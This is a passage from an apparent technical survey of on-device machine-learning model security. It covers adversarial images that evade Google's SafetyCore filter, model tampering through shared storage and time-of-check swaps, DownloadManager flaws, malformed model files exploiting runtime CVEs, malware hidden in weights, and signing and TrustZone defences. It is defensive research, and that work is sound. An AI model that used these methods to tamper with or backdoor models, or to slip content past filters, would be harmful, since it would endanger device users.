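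They don't explain how they reached those files. Android normally prevents other apps from reading a service's private storage, so the researchers probably had full control of their own phone or a copy of its storage. They didn't need to search the phone's memory.

The researchers used their copy of SafetyCore's model to prepare slightly altered images, which the genuine service then misjudged. They never changed the model that SafetyCore itself runs. The paper shows Google Messages blurring three harmless pictures that they sent to an Android device. They say that an explicit image can also be altered to get through without a warning, but for ethical reasons they don't show an example.

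This shows a risk to other people's phones, though not a risk of model replacement. The sender needs control of one phone to copy the model, and then only has to send the recipient a picture. A message filter exists to examine what strangers send, so Huang and colleagues' assumption that the phone's user controls the model's input does not hold for it.

The size of the risk is unclear. Guyomard and colleagues conclude that an attacker could bypass the filter completely with any image, because all Android devices share the same model. Their evidence for this is thin, since it covers only three pictures and one version of the service, and they give no success rate. They note that altered images may stop working when the model changes. Google could therefore disrupt an attack by updating the model, but the attacker could copy the new one and start again.

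### One supplier for many apps

Failures like the Samsung keyboard's are the main argument for letting the platform deliver models. A developer who uses AI packs or Apple's hosting writes much less download code, and so has fewer chances to make the same mistakes. Google and Apple can also pay specialists to examine their own download code, and when they fix a flaw, the fix covers every app that uses the service.

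But the Samsung keyboard also came with the phone, so a model isn't safe just because the phone's maker supplied the software that downloads it. That software needs the same protections as an app's own downloader, and a mistake in it can affect far more people.

Devices that share a model also share its flaws. Agyemang and colleagues found that all 22 iPad models in one of Apple's older formats were identical to the iPhone versions, and that 51 of the 100 compiled models for Apple TV were identical to files on Apple's other devices. An input that fools one copy should fool the rest. The devices also share Core ML, the software that runs the models. One of Apple's hand-gesture models crashed any process that tried to load it through Core ML, on an iPad and on a Mac. Apple reproduced the crash and replied that "it only crashes your own application process", and the researchers agreed that it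 wasn't a security vulnerability.

Outsiders find it harder to examine system models than models bundled with apps. Sun and colleagues could search tens of thousands of app packages automatically. Agyemang and colleagues needed system images or control of a device, and they obtained models from both MobileAsset and TrialAssets only on the virtual iPhone. Researchers therefore have the most trouble collecting the models that Apple can change without a system update.

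Public logs could partly make up for this. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* announces that Google's Android apps released after 1 May 2026 will be listed in an append-only public ledger. If a phone has a Google app released after that date that isn't in the ledger, Google didn't mean to release it, even if its signature is valid. The ledger also covers the parts of Android that Google updates separately, but the announcement doesn't mention model files that an app downloads later. The ledger could therefore show that a Google app is genuine without showing whether the model it downloaded is.

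Private Compute Services includes Protected Download, which Google says can check downloaded resources against such a log, but this doesn't establish that AICore uses it for Gemini Nano. If AICore does, a researcher could confirm that their phone had received an official model, and an intruder would struggle to secretly send altered models to a few people. The check would still accept a model that contained a backdoor when Google published it.

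## Models kept in storage that other apps or the user can write to

An attacker can replace a model in a folder that other apps can write to if the victim's phone has an app the attacker controls with access to that folder. The attacker doesn't need a position on the network or a stolen password. Android has closed many of these folders to other apps since 2018, so older warnings about external storage only partly apply to current phones.

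### Where other Android apps can write

The table shows which other apps can change a file in each location. "The storage permission" is WRITE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE, which has controlled writing to external storage since Android 1.0.

| Location | Android 9 and lower | Android 10 | Android 11 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private storage | None, unless the owning app has opened its files to others | None, with the same exception | None, with the same exception for older apps |
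| The app's own directory in external storage | Any app with the storage permission | Apps with the storage permission that don't use scoped storage | None |
| Shared folders such as Downloads | Any app with the storage permission | Apps with the storage permission that don't use scoped storage; others only if the user selects the file or folder | Apps with "all files" access; some apps built for older versions; others only if the user selects the file or folder |

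The exception for private storage dates from Android's early years, when an app could make its private files accessible to every other app. According to Android Developers' *Storage updates in Android 11*, apps that target Android 9 or later can't do this. An app that targets Android 11 also can't open files that an older app has shared this way.

An app's own directory in external storage wasn't private on older versions of Android. It is easy to mistake for private storage because its path contains "Android/data" and the app's name, the app needs no permission to use it, and Android deletes it when the user uninstalls the app.

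Scoped storage, introduced in Android 10, was meant to change that. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Scoped storage*, an app under these rules can freely read and write its own files, needs the user's direct consent to change another app's photos or videos, and can't access another app's external directory.

The rules apply to the app that tries to open a file, whichever app owns it. On Android 10, any app, including a malicious one, could opt out with a setting in its manifest, so the rules did little to protect a model in another app's external directory. Android 11 closed these directories to all other apps and ignored the opt-out for apps that target Android 11.

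### What scoped storage leaves open

Files in shared folders are still exposed to any app with "all files" access. Android Developers' *Manage all files on a storage device* describes this as read and write access to everything in shared storage, though not to other apps' directories under Android/data. The user has to turn it on in a settings page. Since May 2021, Google Play has also reviewed apps that ask for this access, and it approves mainly apps such as file managers, backup tools and antivirus apps. A malicious app could still be a working file manager, and its users would expect it to ask for this access.

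An attacker can also build an app that targets Android 10, since such an app can still opt out of scoped storage on newer phones. Google Play requires new apps to target a more recent version, so the attacker would have to distribute the app some other way. The attacker would also have to get the user to grant the storage permission.

Users can give an app access to a folder. An app that targets Android 11 can't ask for the whole Downloads folder or the top level of the phone's storage, but it can ask for other folders. Capawesome's *Android Scoped Storage in Capacitor Apps* notes that this access can last through a restart. A user who keeps several large models in one folder for different apps to share may therefore give all those apps lasting access to every model.

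The protection of Android/data can also fail. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-43093* (2024) describes a flaw in the filter that hides sensitive folders in external storage, affecting versions that include Android 12, 13 and 14. Unicode can represent the same name with different sequences of characters, and the filter handled this incorrectly, so a specially written path could get past it. The exposed folders included Android/data, according to exploitDog's *GHSA-9g9p-59w9-vqqc*. An attack needed some action from the user. The vulnerability database GCVE marks the flaw as exploited, based on a list kept by the American cybersecurity agency CISA. None of these records mentions a machine-learning model, so they are not evidence of an attack on one.

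### Files and folders on an iPhone

iOS has no equivalent of Android's storage permission. Each app has its own container, which other apps can't open, and no permission gives an ordinary app access to everyone else's files. A model that an app downloads to its container is therefore about as well protected from other apps as one in private storage on Android.

Exceptions exist only where the developer or the user creates them. A developer can make an app's Documents folder visible in Apple's Files app and to a connected computer, and the user can then replace anything in it. An app can also open a file in place, in another app's visible folder or in iCloud Drive, once the user has selected it. If the user has selected the same file in two apps, one app may be able to change what the other reads. Apps from the same developer can also share a container.

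Language-model apps have good reason to use these exceptions because users want to supply their own models. Unsloth's *How to Run and Deploy LLMs on your iOS or Android Phone* describes putting a fine-tuned model on an iPhone, then loading it and its tokenizer in etLLM, a demonstration app for ExecuTorch. To avoid accidental exposure, developers can keep downloaded models outside the visible Documents folder and use that folder only for imports.

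### The man-in-the-disk attack

In August 2018, the security company Check Point published an attack on Android apps that trusted whatever they found in external storage. *Man-in-the-Disk* (Makkaveev, 2018) describes how it works. An app downloads a file and saves it in external storage, temporarily or permanently. A malicious app with the storage permission overwrites the file. The first app then reads the file back and uses it as if it were unchanged.

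Three of the five apps in the report were using language data of the kind that now usually comes as a model:

- Google Translate kept its offline translation packages in its external directory. The app's translation library read them when the user typed the first letter of a text, so an attacker could overwrite them at any time before that.
- Yandex Translate stored its packages in the same way and had the same weakness.
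- Google's voice assistant downloaded speech-recognition languages to external storage as an archive, then unpacked "machine learning related binaries" into private storage.

The voice assistant unpacked its files into private storage, but it first kept the archive where other apps could change it. If another app altered the archive before the assistant unpacked it, private storage would only protect the altered files from further changes.

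In each of these cases, the attack crashed the library that read the file. Makkaveev found files that caused crashes by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many slightly damaged inputs until one makes it fail. For some apps, including the two translators, his team adapted an existing fuzzing tool to run Android libraries and mutated the translation packages. One library crashed after 15 minutes and another after half a day.

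A crash can reveal a memory error that lets an attacker run code with the app's privileges. Makkaveev says this was possible, but the demonstrations he describes for these apps stop at the crash. None of them shows a translator giving wrong translations or an assistant mishearing a particular word. Like Welton's attack on the Samsung keyboard, they didn't test what a carefully altered model would do.

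All five apps kept the vulnerable files under Android/data. On Android 9 or lower, the malicious app needed only the storage permission, which many harmless apps also requested. On Android 11 or later, the same app couldn't reach those files unless it could also exploit a flaw like the one from 2024. The published attacks mostly no longer work on an up-to-date phone, but they would still work on a model kept in a shared folder if the attacker's app can write to that folder and the victim's app doesn't check the file properly.

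### Altering a model after the check

Xiaomi's browser, another of Makkaveev's examples, did check its file. It downloaded its own updates as app packages and compared each one's SHA-1 hash with the expected value before installing it. But an attacker could swap the file between the check and the installation, which is known as a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

The same can happen to a model. Suppose an app keeps Gemma 4 E2B, a 2.58 GB file, in a shared folder, and the phone can read and hash 500 MB a second. Checking the whole file then takes about 5.2 seconds.

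| Time | What the victim's app does | What is at the model's path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Opens the path and starts hashing | The genuine model |
| 5.2 s | Finishes, and the hash is correct | The genuine model |
| 5.3 s | Prepares to load the model | An altered model, which the malicious app has just moved into place |
| 5.5 s | Gives the path to the runtime, which opens it | The altered model |

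The hash was correct, and so was the comparison. The mistake was to assume that a path always leads to the same bytes. A path is only a name, and the operating system looks it up afresh each time a program opens it. If f(t) stands for the bytes at the path at time t, and h for the expected hash, the app has established that

H(f(5.2)) = h

but the runtime loads f(5.5). The check is useful only if f(5.5) = f(5.2), and in a shared folder the app can't guarantee that.

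(The first line simplifies a little, because the app doesn't read the whole file at one instant. After one second it has hashed the first 500 MB, and an attacker can already change those bytes in place without affecting the result.)

A developer might try to fix this by opening the file once, hashing it and then giving the runtime the same open file instead of the path. This defeats an attacker who moves another file into place, because the open file is still the original, but it doesn't stop one who overwrites bytes inside the original. Some runtimes make this worse by mapping the file into memory, so that the operating system reads parts of it only when the runtime accesses them. A change to the file can then affect a model that is already running.

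The more reliable order is to copy the model into private storage, hash the copy and load the copy. If c is the private copy, the app checks that

H(c) = h

and then loads c, which other ordinary apps can't change in between. An attacker can still tamper with the original during copying, but the copy will then have the wrong hash. Checking the shared file first and copying it afterwards leaves the same gap as before. A small model can also go straight into memory, where the app can hash the bytes and pass those same bytes to the runtime.

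In practice, the gap may be much longer than a third of a second. If an app checks a model only once, after downloading it, and then loads it from a shared folder every morning, an attacker has all day to change it. A single check like xckevin's is reasonable in private storage but would be unsafe in a shared folder.

### DownloadManager's three flaws

Private storage is a good defence only if every system component that handles the file keeps it private. Many Android apps download files through DownloadManager, a system service that runs in the background and retries if the connection fails. Apps request a download by adding a row to a database run by the Download Provider, a component that has also handled downloads for Gmail, Chrome and Google Play.

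In June 2018, Daniel Kachakil of the security company IOActive found three serious flaws in Android's Download Provider. The worst let any app read or change any download, as IOActive's *Android (AOSP) Download Provider Permission Bypass (CVE-2018-9468)* (2019) explains. It affected Android 5.1 to 9, and the attacking app needed no permissions.

The Download Provider was supposed to show each app only its own downloads. When an app requested a download by number, the database query required both the right number and the right owner. But the provider also had an address for "public" downloads, where the query required only the number. The code never checked whether the download was really public, and the numbers ran in sequence, so an app could try each one. The function that opened the downloaded files used the same query to check access, so the mistake exposed the files as well as the list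 of downloads.

Kachakil wrote a demonstration app that watched for new downloads and overwrote them. It targeted certain file types, including images, PDFs, app packages and .bin files. In the survey by Sun and colleagues, .bin was the most common extension for model files. IOActive's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in Android's Download Provider* adds that an attacker could overwrite a file even before it had finished downloading. HTTPS and certificate pinning did not prevent the attack, because it changed the file on the phone.

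Keeping a file in private storage didn't necessarily protect it either. One of the downloads in the advisory, an update for a Google app, was in the Download Provider's private folder. Other apps couldn't open that folder directly, but the provider would open the file for them.

When the demonstration app overwrote downloads from Google Play, users could no longer install or update apps. IOActive doesn't report that the attacker's packages were installed instead. Android's signature check presumably prevented that. A model file gets no such check unless the developer adds one, so an app could have loaded an altered model without any error, though nobody seems to have tried this.

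The other two flaws exposed information. One, introduced by a change in 2016, let an app run its own queries on the download database and read columns that were meant to be restricted. The other, described in IOActive's *Android (AOSP) Download Provider Request Headers Information Disclosure (CVE-2018-9546)* (2019), revealed the headers an app had sent with its download request, which can include cookies or login tokens. If a developer's server required such a token to send a model, another app on the phone could have stolen the token and might then have used it to download the model.

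Google released fixes in September and October 2018 but still advises developers not to use DownloadManager. Android Developers' *Unsafe Download Manager* (2025) recommends downloading inside the app instead, with a networking library such as Cronet, and using Android's WorkManager to schedule the download and retry it if the network fails. Besides the old flaws, the page's reasons are that apps needed the storage permission to use DownloadManager before Android 10, and that the function that reads the download address does little to check that address.

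The advice is sensible, but it doesn't mean every current download through DownloadManager is open to tampering. From Android 10, the service can save a file in the app's own external directory or in the shared Downloads folder. On Android 11 and later, other apps can't open a file in the app's external directory, even if DownloadManager put it there, according to Android Developers. On an up-to-date phone, the choice of folder therefore matters more than the flaws of 2018. An app that does its own downloading can avoid this choice by saving the model straight to private storage.

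### Language models that users import

Apps for running open language models have made shared storage important again, because their users often download a model file of several gigabytes in a browser and want to try it in more than one app. In Vali-98's *ChatterUI*, an open-source Android app, "Import Model" copies the file into the app, while "Use External Model" reads it from its existing location on the phone, which takes slightly longer to load but saves the space of a second copy.

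To tamper with an imported model, another app has to alter the file before ChatterUI copies it. An external model can be altered before any later load, perhaps months after the user first chose it. Importing a 2.58 GB model avoids this longer exposure but uses another 2.58 GB of storage, unless the user deletes the original afterwards.

Several developer guides show the copying approach. Users of a sample chat app from Arm, which designs the processor technology in most phones, download a model such as Gemma 3 to the Downloads folder and then select it. In Arm's *Implement the main activity logic*, the app copies the selected file to private storage as chat.gguf and loads the copy. The code accepts any type of file and doesn't check a hash or signature. The app also asks the user to select a model each time it starts, so the file in Downloads still matters after the first import.

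Another guide, Arm's *Run the LLM locally with AI Chat*, builds a fitness app around Phi-4-mini, a model of about 2.3 GB. The developer uses adb to copy the model from a computer into the app's external directory. When the app first loads the model, it checks that the file is readable and at least 2 GB, then copies it into private storage and uses that copy from then on. The size check would catch a download that stopped halfway, but not an attacker's changes to some of the weights, which would leave the file the same size. On Android 11 or later, another app couldn't have reached the original file, but the person with the computer could, since adb can write to that directory once the owner has unlocked the phone and allowed debugging.

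The Off Grid app goes a little further by checking that an imported file is valid GGUF before copying it, according to Off Grid's *Model Management*. This catches files of the wrong type and some damaged ones, but a model with a backdoor can still be valid GGUF.

Google's AI Edge Gallery, an app for trying out models, can also import a local file. It seems to store downloaded models in its external directory, although the evidence is one user's reading of the code, posted in the forum thread *About the Google AI Edge category*. If the user is right, other apps with the storage permission can access the models on old versions of Android but not on new ones.

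Some guides put the model in /data/local/tmp, a folder that developers use for testing. They include Google's *LLM Inference guide for Android*, PyTorch's guide for running Llama with ExecuTorch and the Android instructions for llama.cpp, a popular runtime for GGUF files. Anyone with adb access can replace a model there. This is unlikely to matter on a developer's own test phone, and a published app can't realistically expect its users to install a model with adb commands. A newer guide from Arm puts the model there temporarily, then moves it into the app's private storage.

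### Tampered files and harmful files

Someone may tamper with a model that a user imports, or the user may choose a file that was harmful from the beginning. Both can have the same result, such as a chat app that recommends a fraudulent website whenever someone asks about banking, but they need different defences.

In tampering, another app changes a good model that the user has chosen. Storage rules help by limiting which apps can write to the file. It also helps if the app that uses the model copies it into private storage and compares the copy's hash with one from the publisher.

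These defenses don't help if the publisher is the attacker, because the harmful file matches its published hash and private storage only stops other apps from changing it. The user has to decide whether to trust the publisher, and the app can help only by limiting what imported models can do. A model that can only write text on the screen is less dangerous than one that can send messages or open links without asking. The app also needs a runtime that can handle deliberately malformed files, since the crashes Makkaveev caused would have been just as possible with a file the user supplied.

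Scoped storage allows an attack that falls between these two cases. An app needs no permission to add its own files to the Downloads collection, so a malicious game could save a backdoored model there under a name like "gemma-3-4b-it-Q4_0.gguf", next to the genuine file the user had already downloaded. The game could do this without changing anyone else's file or breaking any storage rule. In the file picker, the user would see two files with almost the same name and might tap the newer one.

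## Checking a model file before loading it

A user can't easily tell apart two model files with almost the same name, and neither can an app that checks only a file's name, size or format. A substituted file may be a valid model that gives wrong answers, such as a face-recognition model that accepts the attacker's face. Or it may be malformed, containing numbers that make the runtime read or write the wrong part of memory. A malformed file can cause damage while it loads, so the app has to check the file before the runtime opens it.

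### How a malformed file attacks the runtime

A model file contains numbers that the runtime uses to lay out memory. For each tensor (an array of numbers, such as one layer's weights), a GGUF file gives the dimensions, the number format and the data's offset, or position in the file. The runtime multiplies the dimensions by the bytes per number to calculate how much memory the tensor needs, then reads the data from that offset. The .tflite and .pte formats also list the operators to run and their settings. Whoever made the file chose all these numbers, so the runtime has to check each one before using it.

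The multiplication can go wrong because computers usually store sizes in 64 bits. If a result reaches 2⁶⁴, about 18 exabytes, it wraps around and starts again from zero. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind in llama.cpp, which could calculate a size of 4 MB for a tensor that needed exabytes. The record doesn't give the dimensions, but these would have that effect:

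1,048,576 × 4,398,046,511,105 × 4 bytes = 2⁶⁴ + 4,194,304 bytes

The 2⁶⁴ is lost to overflow, leaving 4,194,304 bytes (4 MB), which passes the runtime's memory check. When the app later uses the tensor at its full dimensions, it goes past the end of the 4 MB into memory that holds other data. An attacker who controls what the app writes there may be able to make the app run their code.

Such mistakes are hard to remove completely. *CVE-2025-53630* (2025), an entry in Mend.io's vulnerability database, describes an integer overflow (a wrap-around like this one) in the function that opens GGUF files. The developers fixed it in July 2025 but missed some parts of the same source file. According to *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), an attacker could still make llama.cpp reserve too little memory and then write at least 528 bytes of the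 attacker's data past the end of that memory.

In May 2026, a researcher claimed on the oss-security mailing list to have found more flaws in the GGUF code (*Security Advisory*, 2026). According to the report, one was that llama.cpp set no upper limit on the alignment value, a number whose multiples are the only positions where a tensor's data can start. The report was not an advisory from llama.cpp's maintainers.

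At least five vulnerability records from 2025 cover flaws in how ExecuTorch loads models. NVD's *CVE-2025-54951* (2025) covers a group of buffer overflows, in which the runtime goes past the end of its reserved memory. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54952* (2025) describes an integer overflow that makes the runtime reserve too little memory. The other three, in GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Executorch package*, involve access outside the permitted memory, objects placed outside their own memory areas, and memory areas that overlap.

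Operator settings can cause similar problems. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes a 2021 flaw in the TensorFlow Lite operator that splits a tensor along one axis. A tensor with three dimensions has axes 0, 1 and 2, but the runtime didn't check the axis number. If the file set the axis to 7, the runtime would look up the eighth entry in a list of three and read unrelated memory. A 2022 flaw in the conversion of sparse tensors, a compact form for arrays that are mostly zeros, allowed limited memory writes as well as reads, according to AVID.

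OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3148* (2026) describes a more serious TensorFlow Lite flaw. A crafted model could overwrite the list the memory allocator uses to track memory, which under certain conditions would let an attacker write anywhere in memory. The "2026" in the name is the year of the database entry, and the flaw itself may be older. For example, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-936* (2026) covers a vulnerability first numbered in 2022. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-42627* describes a flaw that does seem to date from 2026, in Arm NN, a different runtime that also reads .tflite files.

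| Runtime | Record | Affected versions | Possible consequence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | CVE-2025-53630 | b5001 up to, but not including, b5854 | Reading and writing outside reserved memory | *CVE-2025-53630* |
| llama.cpp | CVE-2026-33298 | Before b7824 | Code execution | Lutra Security |
| llama.cpp | CVE-2026-27940 | Before b8146 | Writing past the end of reserved memory | NVD |
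| ExecuTorch | CVE-2025-54951 | Before the code change (commit) cea9b23 | Crash or code execution | NVD |
| TensorFlow Lite | CVE-2021-29606 | Before 2.5.0, except the corrected 2.4.2, 2.3.3, 2.2.3 and 2.1.4 | Reading outside an array | AVID |
| TensorFlow Lite | CVE-2022-23560 | Before 2.8.0, except the corrected 2.7.1, 2.6.3 and 2.5.3 | Limited reading and writing outside an array | AVID |
| Arm NN | CVE-2026-42627 | Up to 27 March 2026 | Crash | OffSeq |

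These records describe what an attacker might achieve, but none reports an attack on a phone. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-54951* shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation of ExecuTorch's buffer overflows by 12 August 2025. An attacker who ran code this way would have only the app's permissions, but those include access to its private files.

The severity also depends on how the model file reaches the app. In its entry on the 2025 llama.cpp flaw, Mend.io rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10, assuming that an attacker can send the file over a network and that the user doesn't have to do anything. This fits an app that downloads models automatically. In its own entry, Lutra Security assumes that the file is already on the device and that the user has to open it, which fits an app that lets users import models.

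Many apps ship their own copy of the runtime, so updating Android or iOS doesn't patch that copy. The developer has to release an app update with a newer runtime, and until users install it, an attacker can still exploit the old flaw with a malformed model.

### Malware hidden in the weights

A model file can also carry an attacker's program without exploiting any flaw in the runtime. *MalModel* hides an Android program in a model's weights (preprint, Hua, Bai and colleagues, 2024; journal version, Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

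A weight stored in 32 bits has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent, which sets its scale, and 23 for its exact value. Changing the last byte alters the weight by at most about 0.003%, and changing the last two by less than 0.8%. Changing three also overwrites one bit of the exponent, so a weight can become almost four times too large or too small. MalModel therefore tries one byte per weight first, then two, and uses three only if the program it is hiding won't fit otherwise. In one test, it hid a 2.09 MB program in a 4.73 MB model, and accuracy fell by 0.4%.

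Small models have less room for hidden data than the preprint suggests. Its worked example has two layers with 192 and 1,600 weights, and it gives their capacity as 921,600 bytes. That figure comes from multiplying the layer sizes, but they should be added, which gives 3 × (192 + 1,600) = 5,376 bytes. Hiding data in a model quantized to 8 bits would be even harder, because each weight has only one byte and changing it could change the whole value.

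A genuine app would never run the hidden program, because its runtime only does arithmetic with the weights. The attacker has to add code to the app's machine-learning library that detects a trigger in the input, using a detector adapted from DeepPayload, then collects the hidden bytes from the weights and runs them. The attack worked on 24 of 58 apps from Google Play, and VirusTotal flagged none of the modified apps. But the victim would have to install the repackaged app. Putting just the altered model on a download server would only give users a slightly less accurate model.

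### What the app should verify

A developer who changes the model only in app updates can put the model's hash in the app package. To release new models without updating the app, the developer needs to sign them. *Smart App Attack* (2022) recommends that machine-learning frameworks offer "signature-based model loading", but describes the purpose as ensuring that only trusted users run the model. To prevent tampering, the app has to verify who approved the file.

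The developer creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key away from the delivery server, and puts the public key in the app package. The app can use the public key to verify a signature but not to make one. The package's own signature covers the public key, so an attacker can't change it without repackaging the app.

For each new model, the developer writes a short record:

m = (app identity, model name, version v, hash h)

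The developer signs m with the private key, which produces a signature s. The app then receives the file f together with m and s, and loads f only if

- s is a valid signature on m under the public key in the package
- the app identity and model name are the expected ones
- v ≥ v_min
- H(f) = h

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and v_min is the lowest version the app still accepts. The bytes in f must be the ones the runtime will load, so an app that gets the file from shared storage should hash its private copy.

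The record should list a hash for every file that affects the result. If an attacker swaps the "cat" and "dog" lines in a label list, a correct model's output will label cats as dogs. Language models also need a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and its files can be malformed too. *CVE-2026-1260* (2026), a post on the programmers' site DEV Community, describes a memory flaw in Google's SentencePiece tokenizer library that a malicious file could trigger, and that version 0.2.1 fixed. If the files arrive in an archive, the app should verify the archive before unpacking it, so that the unpacking code never processes a misleading path.

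#### Choosing the minimum version

It is better to put v_min in the signed record and raise it only when an older version turns out to be dangerous than to have the app raise it after every successful update. An app that raised it every time couldn't return to the previous model after repeated crashes, which xckevin's app can do. The app stores the highest v_min it has received. Clearing the app's data deletes that number, so the package should also contain a starting value.

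The minimum doesn't help if an attacker blocks the update that raises it. An expiry date in the record would limit how long the phone could keep using the old model, but the feature would also stop working for anyone who stays offline past that date.

#### Losing the private key

If the developer loses the private key, installed copies of the app can't accept a new model until users update the app. The developer can avoid this by putting a second public key in the package and keeping the matching private key somewhere else. A stolen key is worse than a lost one, because an attacker can use it to sign their own models, and old copies of the app will accept them. Such an attack is more likely if the developer keeps the key on the delivery server or in the automatic system that publishes models, since an intruder there could both alter a model and sign it.

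### One model and eight omissions

Suppose a company makes a payment app that downloads a face-recognition model. The current model is version 7. Version 5 would accept a printed photograph of the user, so the company has set the minimum version to 6. The app treats two faces as the same person if the model's similarity score is at least 0.80, a threshold stored in a settings file. The company also makes a photo album app and signs both apps' models with the same key. The album's model groups faces that look roughly alike, and its inputs and outputs have the same shape as the payment model's.

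In every row of the table, the attacker controls the download server and wants to use a victim's phone to pay from the victim's account. In the last row, the attacker also has an app on the phone that can write to shared storage.

| What the check leaves out | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| The signature: the app only compares the file with a hash from the server | Replace the model and the hash together |
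| A public key in the package: the app gets the key from the server | Replace the key and sign an altered model with their own |
| The hash in the signed record | Send an altered model with the genuine record for version 7 |
| The app identity and model name | Send the album's genuine model, which may accept anyone who looks a bit like the user |
| The minimum version | Send the genuine version 5 and hold up a photograph |
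| The version number in the signed record | Send version 5 labelled as version 8 |
| The settings file | Lower the matching score from 0.80 to 0.10 and leave the model alone |
| Hashing the same bytes that the runtime loads | Swap the file after the check and before the app loads it |

The attacks with the album's model and with version 5 use only models that the company made and signed. Scanning these models for backdoors wouldn't help, because they don't contain any.

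### Encrypting a model doesn't authenticate it

Encryption makes a file unreadable without the key, but it doesn't necessarily reveal that someone has changed the file. Some common methods turn the secret key into a long stream of bits, k, and combine it with the original file, p:

c = p ⊕ k

The symbol ⊕ compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they're the same. Applying k again undoes the encryption, so c ⊕ k = p. Now suppose an attacker knows p and wants the app to load p\* instead. They replace the encrypted file with

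c\* = c ⊕ p ⊕ p\*

and the app decrypts it to

c\* ⊕ k = p\*

For example, let p = 1010 and k = 0110, so c = 1100. To change the last bit of p and get 1011, the attacker sends 1100 ⊕ 1010 ⊕ 1011 = 1101. The app then computes 1101 ⊕ 0110 = 1011.

The attacker needs the decrypted model for this, but not the secret key. They can take the model from memory on their own phone, as Sun and colleagues did. If every phone receives the same encrypted file, the attacker can prepare one replacement that works on all of them, but they still need a way to get it onto the victims' phones.

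Authenticated encryption prevents this by adding a tag that only someone with the secret key can compute. However, the app needs the same key to check the tag, so if all copies share one key, an analyst who extracts it from their own copy can make valid tags for every other copy. A signature doesn't have this problem because the app contains only the public key. But a signature doesn't hide the model, so a developer who wants to prevent both copying and tampering also needs encryption.

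Researchers have put more work into preventing copying. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 papers and found that half of the proposed defences, but about a quarter of the attack papers, dealt with attacks on intellectual property, such as model theft. Core ML encryption also focuses on preventing copying.

### MMGuard

Hua, Li and Wang's *MMGuard* tries to prevent both with one tool. It uses what they call mutual authentication, in which the app checks that nobody has altered the model, and the model works properly only in the right app.

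To make the model depend on the app, MMGuard changes the weights in one or more convolutional layers, which look for local patterns in an image. It uses a secret from the developer to generate a pseudorandom number for each weight. If W stands for the original weights and K for these numbers, the file stores

W′ = W − K

When the app runs the model, it regenerates K and passes it in as an extra input, which the model adds back to the weights. If a weight is 0.30 and its number in K is 0.75, the file contains −0.45, and the original app recovers 0.30. If a thief's app supplies 0.10 instead, it gets −0.35. With enough wrong weights, the model becomes useless. In the paper's example, a stolen model labelled a picture of a table and chairs as a purse.

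To detect tampering, MMGuard replaces the app's TensorFlow library with a modified version. The first time the app uses the model, this library computes the file's MD5 hash and stops if it doesn't match a stored value.

With MMGuard, five image classifiers took 46% to 69% longer to start in tests, which added almost a second for ResNet50. (The paper gives the lowest figure as 50%, but its times for MobileNet, 244 and 356 milliseconds, give 46%.) Running the models took at most 3% longer. MMGuard automatically protected 37 of 58 real apps, and most of the failures involved file formats, model types or operators that it couldn't handle.

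People can now create two files with the same MD5 hash, but an attacker here would have to match the hash of a file that somebody else made, which is still impractical. Where the app keeps the expected hash and the secret matters more. Hua and colleagues suggest trusted hardware or a server. If the hash is in the app package, anyone who repackages the app can change it. The default secret, the app's signature, also seems a poor choice if it means the signing certificate, since anyone with the package can read that.

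Huang and colleagues add that the scheme depends on code in the app, which an attacker can repackage or modify while it runs. An analyst could also copy the original weights from memory once the model has added K back.

### What trusted hardware adds

Trusted hardware can keep the secret key, the expected hash and the checking code where neither the app nor Android can change them. Many phones have Arm's TrustZone, which divides the processor's work between a normal side that runs the operating system and apps, and a secure side that runs its own small operating system. Running a language model entirely on the secure side is difficult because the model needs several gigabytes of protected memory and, for reasonable speed, the phone's neural processor.

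*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how slow a simple version would be. The test used Llama-3-8B, a language model that takes up 8 GB at 8 bits per weight, and a 512-token prompt. Starting the model on the secure side took 11.6 seconds, including up to 4.2 seconds to obtain memory in one continuous block and 0.9 seconds to decrypt the weights. Processing the prompt without the neural processor took another 164 seconds.

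TZ-LLM hides much of the loading time by decrypting later layers while it computes earlier ones. It also lets the secure side temporarily use the neural processor. A full driver for that processor has about 60,000 lines of code, and a mistake in any line could weaken the secure side, so TZ-LLM puts only about 1,000 lines there and leaves the rest on the normal side. It generates text 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly than a version outside TrustZone that loads the model in the same overlapping way, in addition to the longer wait for the first token mentioned earlier. The overhead is low, but it was measured on a development board with a Rockchip processor, not on a commercial phone.

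TZ-LLM is designed to keep the model secret from someone who controls the normal side. It doesn't cover physical attacks on the memory chips or attacks that use indirect clues such as timing (side channels). If the model in a system like this starts computing before the whole file has loaded, a single hash over the file would detect changes too late, so the developer would have to sign a separate hash for each part.

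Other systems do most of the computation outside the trusted hardware. *ASGARD* (2025) says that earlier designs that kept everything inside it either ran only on the main processor or needed substantial changes to other companies' closed software. One alternative is to disguise the weights, send them to an ordinary graphics or neural processor for the heavy calculations, and correct the results inside the trusted hardware.

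*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a weakness that several of these designs share. The weights form a table, and the disguises include reordering its columns and multiplying each one by a secret number. Multiplying a column doesn't change the direction it points in; (3, 4) multiplied by 2 is (6, 8), which points the same way. If the developer fine-tuned a public model, the columns of the two models will point in similar directions, so an attacker can use the public model to help undo the disguise. The researchers' attack, Collapse, also removes disguises that add secret numbers to the weights, then trains the result further on a small amount of data. It produced close imitations of the protected models. The researchers propose stronger disguises, but they have tested them only against Collapse and don't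 claim they will withstand every attack.

Zhou and colleagues assume that the phone's owner records everything on the normal side but carries out the calculations correctly. Their results therefore don't cover an owner who returns false answers from the graphics processor, which a fraudster applying for a loan in someone else's name has a reason to do.

A fraudster could also repackage the app so that it ignores the trusted hardware and runs another model in ordinary memory. The lender can prevent this by having its server accept only results that the trusted hardware has signed. An app that makes its decision on the phone has no server to make this check, so a repackaged version can use the other model's answer.

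### Checks that pass when they shouldn't

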